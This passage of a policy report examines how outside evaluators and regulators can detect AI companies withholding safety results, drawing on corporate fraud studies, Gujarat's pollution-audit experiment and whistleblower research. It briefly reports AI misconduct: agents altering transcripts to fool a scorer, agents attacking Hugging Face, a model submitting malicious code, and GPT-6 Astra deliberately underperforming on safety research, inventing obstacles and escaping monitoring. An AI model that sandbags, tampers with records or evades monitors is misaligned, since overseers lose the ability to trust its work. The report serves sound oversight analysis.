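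METR is also allowed to say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. These conversations are important for detecting concealment, because an evaluator who hears about an unfamiliar test can go and look for it. But METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

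Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has more to lose than METR if its relationship with Anthropic goes badly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

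OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI admits that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
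- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding only because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

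OpenAI restricts embedded assessors' conversations with staff much more than Anthropic does. If an employee approaches the assessors without OpenAI's advance approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who knows that a manager hid a test therefore has no discreet way to tell an assessor through this programme. The rule is especially unfortunate so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over outside contacts.

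OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its content. Very little outside work at AI companies has met that high standard. A more practical criticism, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

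| Review | What outsiders could see | Who controlled publication | Could they reveal that something was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | Transcripts, message board, nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Yes |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring system, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it | Not independently |
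| METR at Anthropic, speed of AI research, August–October 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact | Yes |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | METR, with redactions in narrow categories | Yes, and it can dispute the reasons |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models and training records; approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes |

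Outsiders have more control over the evidence when they run a test themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute could replay the scenario to investigate the model's behaviour, and it published its findings in October. Anthropic could not have kept this result from the institute. Outside evaluators can also have embarrassing failures of their own to disclose. In this case, the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

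### Why questioning a model is not enough

Many outside tests still consist largely of questioning a model and studying its answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such tests miss too much. An auditor who can also examine and modify a model's internal workings can attack it more effectively and bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. The paper also recommends giving auditors the company's code, data, documents and internal test results. Those records matter most for finding withheld results, because questioning a model cannot reveal which tests its developer ran.

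For its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) could query the model, read its raw reasoning and use a version without guardrails. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and answered a questionnaire, and its communications and legal team had to approve the published account. By then, agents at OpenAI had been using improvised message boards for weeks. METR could hardly have discovered the boards by testing the model, so it depended on OpenAI to mention them in its answers. Two months later, transcripts and internal messages made their use obvious.

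Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company.
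- Level 3 takes still less for granted, and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- Level 4 lets the auditor rule out material deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

The August investigation at OpenAI fits level 1 best. It came close to level 2 in two respects: the investigators' access to transcripts and interviews went well beyond what most evaluators receive, and random sampling made them less dependent on OpenAI's word. But the investigation covered one incident, did not examine the company's safeguards and decisions, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. METR's new arrangement at Anthropic could reach level 2 if it works as promised. Neither would allow an auditor to rule out that executives had hidden a result.

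### Security objections

AI companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. An evaluator with broad access might learn how a company trains its models, and the same few organisations work for several competitors. A leak could also spread dangerous knowledge, such as a method for getting past safeguards.

Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

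Companies can give outside investigators access while protecting much of their confidential information. During the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, staff accompanied the outside researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to a small group of its staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to selected auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

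Even with these measures, someone could remember a valuable idea and use it elsewhere. That risk is a good reason to be careful with training methods and model designs, but a much weaker reason to withhold a list of safety tests and their results, which would be less useful to a rival.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show an auditor. That would reduce leaks, but the auditor would then have to trust the AI.

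### When AI distorts the evidence

The August investigators already had to trust AI more than they wanted to. The transcripts were far too long for the three of them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them and summarise what it found. The model made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of their own actions. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

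Some of the underlying records were unreliable too. Agents had altered parts of a small share of the transcripts to fool the test's scorer. The alterations the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out others that were better hidden. A company could therefore hand over every record in good faith and still give an outsider a partly false account.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for its own incidents. In July, it used AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and announced three intrusions. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. A company can therefore uncover a result while preparing for an outside review, before the reviewer has read anything.

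AI may also weaken the safety work that produces the evidence. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. On closely matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research into making models more capable, but only about 10% when the work was described as safety research. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect this behavior.

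GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such gap, so this problem probably did not affect the August investigation. But a company that used a model like Astra to build a test for dangerous abilities might get a weak test and a reassuringly low score. Its researchers could honestly report that score to executives, directors and outside evaluators without any of them knowing that a better test would have found a danger. To catch this, someone would have to repeat some of the work without the model, or give the model the same task under a different description and compare the results.

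## Who uncovers corporate misconduct, and how much stays hidden

The known incidents at AI companies are too few and too varied to show which checks find hidden results most often. There are many more known cases of corporate fraud, and one group of researchers has found a way to estimate how much fraud was never exposed.

### Who exposed large American frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, then removed suits against smaller companies and weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. Almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the sample may include some gross negligence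 and honest mistakes.

The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the misconduct. Often it was not the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous for warning about Enron's accounts, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud.

In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Someone else exposed the other 152:

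| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes protecting investors from false accounts, together exposed fewer than one in five cases. Journalists played a larger role in the biggest scandals. When the researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%.

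Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by who has the information and who gains from revealing it. Employees come across evidence through their work, while a short seller has to look for it. Auditors also see inside the company, but they risk losing the client if they speak up. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud soon lost that client, compared with about 15% of auditors who had a fraudulent client and did not expose it. Exposing a fraud did not bring auditors significantly more new clients.

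After Enron, auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. The researchers link this to a new auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. This suggests that auditors find more when they are held responsible for what they miss.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, covers a broader set of cases in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Its members investigated the 2,402 cases, from 143 countries, between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and managers' reviews 13%. External audit uncovered only about 2%, although 83% of the organisations had an outside auditor for their accounts. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers about a third.

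These figures describe a different problem from withheld safety results. About 90% of the cases involved employees stealing or misusing their employer's assets, with a median loss of $104,000. Companies usually want to catch thieves, but may be less eager to catch a manager who hid a test result to launch a product on time. False financial statements are a closer comparison, but only 6% of the cases involved them. The choice of respondents may also matter, because 22% were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors. Each respondent described the largest case they had personally investigated.

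Boards heard about only 25% of the frauds that were discovered. That may be reasonable for small thefts. But 46% of the organisations did not refer the case to the police, and 35% of those gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Official crime figures therefore miss some cases that companies know about.

### Why a share of known cases is not a detection rate

These studies count only frauds that came out, and they don't show how many frauds each group had a chance to find, so they aren't enough to conclude that tips work or that external audits fail.

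Suppose companies hide 300 bad test results and 100 eventually come out, 40 through employees and 10 through auditors. The employees' share is four times the auditors'. But suppose also that employees knew about all 300 results, while auditors examined the records behind only 20. Then employees revealed about 13% of the results they knew about, and auditors found half of those they examined. A regulator who looked only at the shares might cut the audit budget when it should be paying for more audits.

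The same caution applies to the AI incidents of 2026. According to public accounts, no audit uncovered any of them, but almost no one had done an audit that could have.

A check can also prevent misconduct without detecting any. If executives publish a bad result because they expect an auditor to find it, the auditor's effect won't appear in any list of detected cases.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

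To estimate a detection rate, researchers need a group of companies in which almost all the fraud came out. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the former clients of Arthur Andersen as this group. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including Enron. After Enron collapsed in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old problems. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for another scandal.

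The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide large listed companies into those that Andersen audited in 2001 (353) and the rest (2,404).
2. Count only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. Companies did not see Andersen's collapse coming, so they could not have cleaned up their accounts in advance.
3. Calculate how often misconduct came out in each group. For accounts that a company later had to correct, excluding clerical errors, the published totals imply 51 of Andersen's 353 clients (14.4%) and 117 of the other 2,404 companies (4.9%).
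4. Divide the rate under normal scrutiny by the rate under heavy scrutiny. Here, 4.9% divided by 14.4% gives about 0.34.

If both groups misreported equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case among Andersen's clients, normal scrutiny exposes about 34% of such cases. The same calculation gives 29% for frauds that auditors detected, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for SEC enforcement actions. The study's best estimate, which combines corrected accounts with frauds that auditors detected, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On that basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

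The result depends most on the assumption that heavy scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If it exposed only 80% of them, the normal detection rate would be 26%, not 33%. The researchers therefore treat 33% as an upper limit.

The true rate could be above that limit if the other assumption is wrong. If Andersen's clients had committed 50% more fraud than other companies, normal scrutiny would be finding about half of all fraud. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of the measures counted only misconduct that was eventually caught, so they are weak evidence about hidden misconduct. The other four were statistical warning signs in the accounts. The researchers repeated the test for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, and found no significant difference between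 the groups.

New auditors might also have insisted on correcting doubtful figures that other auditors would have reasonably accepted, in which case some of the gap in corrected accounts would reflect caution, not hidden misconduct. The estimate is still much better than a guess, and makes it hard to believe that ordinary checks catch most corporate fraud.

### Companies' internal reporting systems

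The largest study of internal reporting suggests that directors should often worry more when employees send in few complaints than when they send in many. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them.

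An earlier version of the study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), found that companies whose use of internal whistleblowing systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

More reports could help by letting managers fix problems before anyone sues. But well-run companies may both encourage people to speak up and have fewer problems anyway, and the study can't fully separate these explanations. NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, supplied the data, and the researchers could not read the text of the reports.

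About 55% of reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which the law required these reporting systems. A board at an AI company could receive hundreds of reports a year and none about safety testing. It would learn more from the number of reports about safety testing than from the total, and from how many employees say in an anonymous survey that they would feel able to make such a report.

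### Money for whistleblowers

The United States pays some whistleblowers large rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Since 2010, the SEC has also offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a case, if those penalties exceed $1 million.

Dyck and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by comparing healthcare with other industries. The government pays many healthcare bills, so employees there are more likely to qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of frauds in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how heavily the government regulates each industry and how many layers of management its companies have. The percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases,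 though, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos reached a similar conclusion from several thousand False Claims Act lawsuits in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Court rulings had made rewards more attractive in some parts of the country and less attractive in others. Where the incentives grew stronger, people filed more suits and a larger share ended in settlements. Rewards may also deter fraud. Berger and Lee found in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) that accounting fraud became less likely at companies newly exposed to the SEC's programme.

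A smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries, which doesn't support critics' argument that large rewards attract weak or malicious claims. But court cases leave out many bad tips that regulators throw away. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. An AI regulator with a few technical specialists could struggle to sort through even a tenth as many.

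Another objection is that employees will go straight to the government before the company can fix the problem. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after the SEC's rewards began, which fits this concern but could have other causes. But the SEC has said that about 80% of the insiders who won awards had first raised the matter within their company. That figure covers only successful whistleblowers, who may have been unusually patient. The harm from bypassing internal channels depends on how well those channels work. An internal report would have achieved little at Volkswagen, where managers told engineers to destroy the evidence.

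Rewards that grow with the penalty can encourage people to wait, which is a more serious flaw for AI safety. An accountant who delays a report for a year may get a larger reward because the fraud has grown. An evaluator who waits until after a dangerous model is released might do much more harm. A fixed payment for an early, well-documented warning would reduce the temptation to wait.

### What happens to people who speak up

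Employees exposed 27 of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The paper gives both 37% and 45% as the share of these employees who hid their identity. Among those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many had to leave their industry, and some moved to another town to escape harassment.

The 82% can't be taken as the risk every employee faces, partly because it is based on fewer than 20 people. The true risk could be higher, because people who expected severe retaliation may have stayed silent. It could also be lower, because some of these employees may have gone public only after losing their jobs for other reasons. Surveys don't give a more precise figure. In those by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US research group, the share of employees who said they suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct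 rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. Such a large change in three years suggests that the answers depend heavily on circumstances or on how people understand the question.

Legal protection alone may do little to change this. The fraud study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protections led more employees to expose fraud, but the study's data end in 2004, two years after the act passed. Still, the right to sue after being fired is a poor substitute for a career, and even a successful lawsuit can take years.

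### Inspecting the auditors

Auditors have better access to company records than almost any other outsider, so it matters whether they can be made to do more with that access. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors pick audits and read the auditors' files.

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used this difference in access to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, gave more warnings that a client might fail, and had clients whose accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation.

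*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded to audit inspections. Inspections reached different audit firms and clients at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of inspection from general changes after Enron. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the new inspection system, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither study counts frauds directly, but together they are fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits.

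Inspection doesn't make auditors reliable. In 2023, inspectors from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The regulator picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspections also work less well if auditors know in advance what inspectors will read. In 2019, KPMG's American firm agreed to pay $50 million after former staff used stolen information about upcoming inspections to improve their files, and after other employees cheated on training exams.

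California's planned register of AI auditors gives the state power to investigate them. Regular, unannounced inspections of their files would go further. Inspectors could find out whether an auditor had accepted a company's list of tests without checking it against any other record, and they would not need to decide whether the model is dangerous to do so.

### Differences at AI companies

Fewer people may be able to recognise a hidden result at an AI company than other corporate misconduct. Hundreds of employees can see that a warehouse is empty, but perhaps five know that a biology trial took place and understand what it found. If each person who knows independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% with 100 people and 23% with five. Anonymous reporting also offers much less protection in a group of five, because managers can easily guess who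 sent the report.

The employees who do understand may own a lot of shares. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016) that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts. Those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. Stock may discourage reporting even when the company doesn't intend it to, because an evaluator whose warning delays a launch could lose more than a year's salary in share value. Some AI researchers care enough about safety to accept that loss, and the warnings from OpenAI's staff in 2026 show that owning shares doesn't stop everyone from speaking up.

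AI companies also can't rely on customers and suppliers to notice withheld safety results, although these groups supply about a third of the tips in the fraud examiners' data. Unlike a missing delivery, a page about biological weapons left out of a system card would go unnoticed outside the company, and if the danger never led to an attack, there would be no victim to complain.

Whistleblower rewards hardly cover this gap. An employee could claim one from the SEC if hiding a safety result had also misled investors and led to a large enough penalty. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers but does not pay them. Even if California offered 30% of its fines, an employee could receive at most $300,000 for one violation, and might then be out of work for years. A larger reward would have to come from a separate fund or much larger fines.

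The estimate that one-third of fraud comes to light can't be applied to AI safety results. Accounting has settled rules, yearly audits and many experienced critics with money at stake, so the share of withheld results that comes to light at AI companies might well be smaller. It could also be larger, because many of their employees joined partly out of concern about safety. Anthropic's July 2026 review of old test records resembled the search through Andersen's former clients in that a scandal elsewhere prompted it and it found intrusions nobody had noticed. But it had no comparison group. To calculate a detection rate for AI, a regulator could choose some model releases at random, examine all their test records, and compare the number of hidden results found with the number that came to light under ordinary checks at similar releases.

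## Experiments on auditors' honesty and on disclosure

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as AI companies choose and pay theirs. Economists and the state's regulator changed that arrangement for half of a group of factories, and compared auditors' reports with independent checks at randomly chosen factories. False readings fell by about 80% under the new arrangement.

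### Gujarat's old audit system

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. A factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

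The system had respectable safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the reports unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. So many auditors must have skipped some measurements and written down plausible numbers.

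### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found. The researchers raised the money, so the plants paid nothing.
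- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the audit, and sampled the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

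Late in the second year, the engineers also took unannounced measurements at some plants under the old rules. In their ordinary reports, auditors had said that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it.

Most of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers' readings did not cluster in that range, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, so the auditors had probably made up many of theirs.

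| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reporting fell sharply but did not end. Auditors under the new rules still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

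Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% fall.

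The size of that fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also increased the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where readings were up to one and a half times the limit. Honest AI audits may similarly change little if companies expect only a small fine for what the auditor finds.

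The new rules also did not get significantly more plants to file reports. Each year, 26% to 36% of the plants in each group filed none. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but the researchers saw signs that, among plants under the old rules, especially dirty ones were avoiding the audit.

### Which part worked

The new rules applied random assignment, central pay, re-measurement and the accuracy bonus together at every plant they covered, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. Testing each part separately would have required several groups, and 473 plants were too few for that.

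Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with some re-measurement. Without re-measurement, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. A randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the work if the fee did not cover its cost.

Reported pollution under the new rules drifted downwards during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. No such jump occurred at the other plants, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. However, the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed. Auditors at plants under the old rules also reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked their work, which is tentative evidence that re-measurement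 mattered by itself.

A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% fall in false readings. Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the study, the board approved random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic experts in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them, and the plants pay a fixed fee.

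The reformed system still had problems several years later. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor (CAG), describes a check of audit reports on 26 industrial plants for 2017 to 2019. Some air readings in the reports did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The board had not asked auditors for missing data, and the public could not read the reports. The state had also abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the board's workload had grown several times over.

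This had no comparison group, and emissions vary from day to day, so it was not a test of random assignment. A regulator also needs enough staff to read the reports honest auditors send, and an AI office with a handful of specialists could easily have too few as well.

### Random inspections and the regulator's judgment

The same economists ran a second experiment with the board's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

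The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison, but it is a strong argument against choosing every inspection at random.

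This is consistent with the first experiment, because assigning auditors at random stops a plant from picking a friendly one, even though choosing plants at random sends inspectors to many that are clean. An AI regulator could assign auditors at random and still let them concentrate on suspicious tests, such as a biology test that the company reran after a bad score. It should keep some checks random so that the company can't predict what auditors will ignore.

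The right balance between random and targeted checks will probably change over time. Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with their plants, but Duflo and colleagues found that the inspectors had poor information about pollution. A new AI office would know much less about where companies hide bad results, so it might need more random checks at first, partly to learn where the problems are.

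### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news, as the economic theory of disclosure assumes.

In one laboratory game, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more when their guesses are accurate, and senders earn more when the guesses are high. Everyone knows that the sender has a number, so the game removes any doubt about whether a test took place. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers should guess 1 when they see nothing.

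Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders who expected receivers to be lenient were the most inclined to withhold, and on average senders judged receivers' leniency correctly.

Suppose senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s, so the hidden numbers average 1.33. If receivers guess 2 when they see nothing, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it and a sender with a 2 loses nothing, so the hiding continues. Senders stop gaining from it only if receivers learn to guess lower.

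Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Readers of system cards are in the same position, because they almost never learn what a company left out. They may also not notice that anything is missing. Players in the laboratory see a blank where the number should be, but readers will notice that a system card lacks a novice trial only if they know that such trials are a normal part of biological testing.

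Regulators and specialist journalists are probably more suspicious than people playing for small sums, so the result applies best to customers and the general public. It also suggests that a regulator could cheaply improve disclosure by publishing a standard list of tests and marking each one "reported", "not run" or "withheld" for every model. When a withheld result later came out, the regulator could publish it beside the original entry, giving readers the feedback they normally lack.

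### Auditors who believe their own bias

Gujarat's auditors recorded numbers they must often have known were false. Auditors can also favour a client without realising it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, described experiments on this unconscious bias.

In one experiment, Bazerman and colleagues gave students the same information about a fictional company that was up for sale, and had some play the buyer's auditor and others the seller's. They then asked each student for a private estimate of the company's value and promised to reward accuracy. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did. The students had no reason to lie at that point, so they had apparently come to believe the figure that suited their client.

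In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of accounting. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept the company's accounting than those who imagined working for someone else. The relationship was hypothetical, and the auditors stood to gain nothing from it. Years of fees and friendship with a real client might influence auditors more, though real auditors also have supervisors and risk being sued.

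A reward for accuracy coincided with more honest reports in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the students' estimates. The most likely reason is that pollution in a sample can be measured with an instrument, while valuing a company takes judgment, and a financial reward can't correct a sincere opinion as easily as it can discourage people from misreporting a number they know.

AI evaluations need both kinds of honesty, in reporting measurements and in giving opinions. The number of questions a model answered is close to an instrument reading once everyone agrees on the scoring, but whether those answers would give "meaningful help" to a novice is an opinion. It would help to have experts form such opinions by grading transcripts without knowing which company made the model or which conclusion the company prefers. A second group that had never worked for the company could regrade a sample.

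### Experiments on rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Real whistleblowing cases leave out most of the people who stayed silent. Experimenters can observe everyone who had a chance to report.

In an experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), volunteers played employees who could report a manager for breaking the law in a way that made money but harmed the public. Financial rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken people's other motives. When participants faced public judgment, they reported more if the public understood the harm and less if it didn't. This is discouraging for AI evaluators, because few people outside the field can tell how serious a missing test result is.

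Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct and found that money could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. Some AI safety researchers probably feel such a duty. A payment meant to replace lost income might offend them less than a bounty, though the survey did not compare the two.

Legal protection for whistleblowers can also encourage false reports. In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), employees could report an employer's misconduct and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. Some employees who risked dismissal for poor work could protect themselves by making a false report. When the law protected anyone who claimed to believe the accusation, both true and false reports increased. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate,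 which weakened deterrence. Requiring some factual basis for a report reduced the problem.

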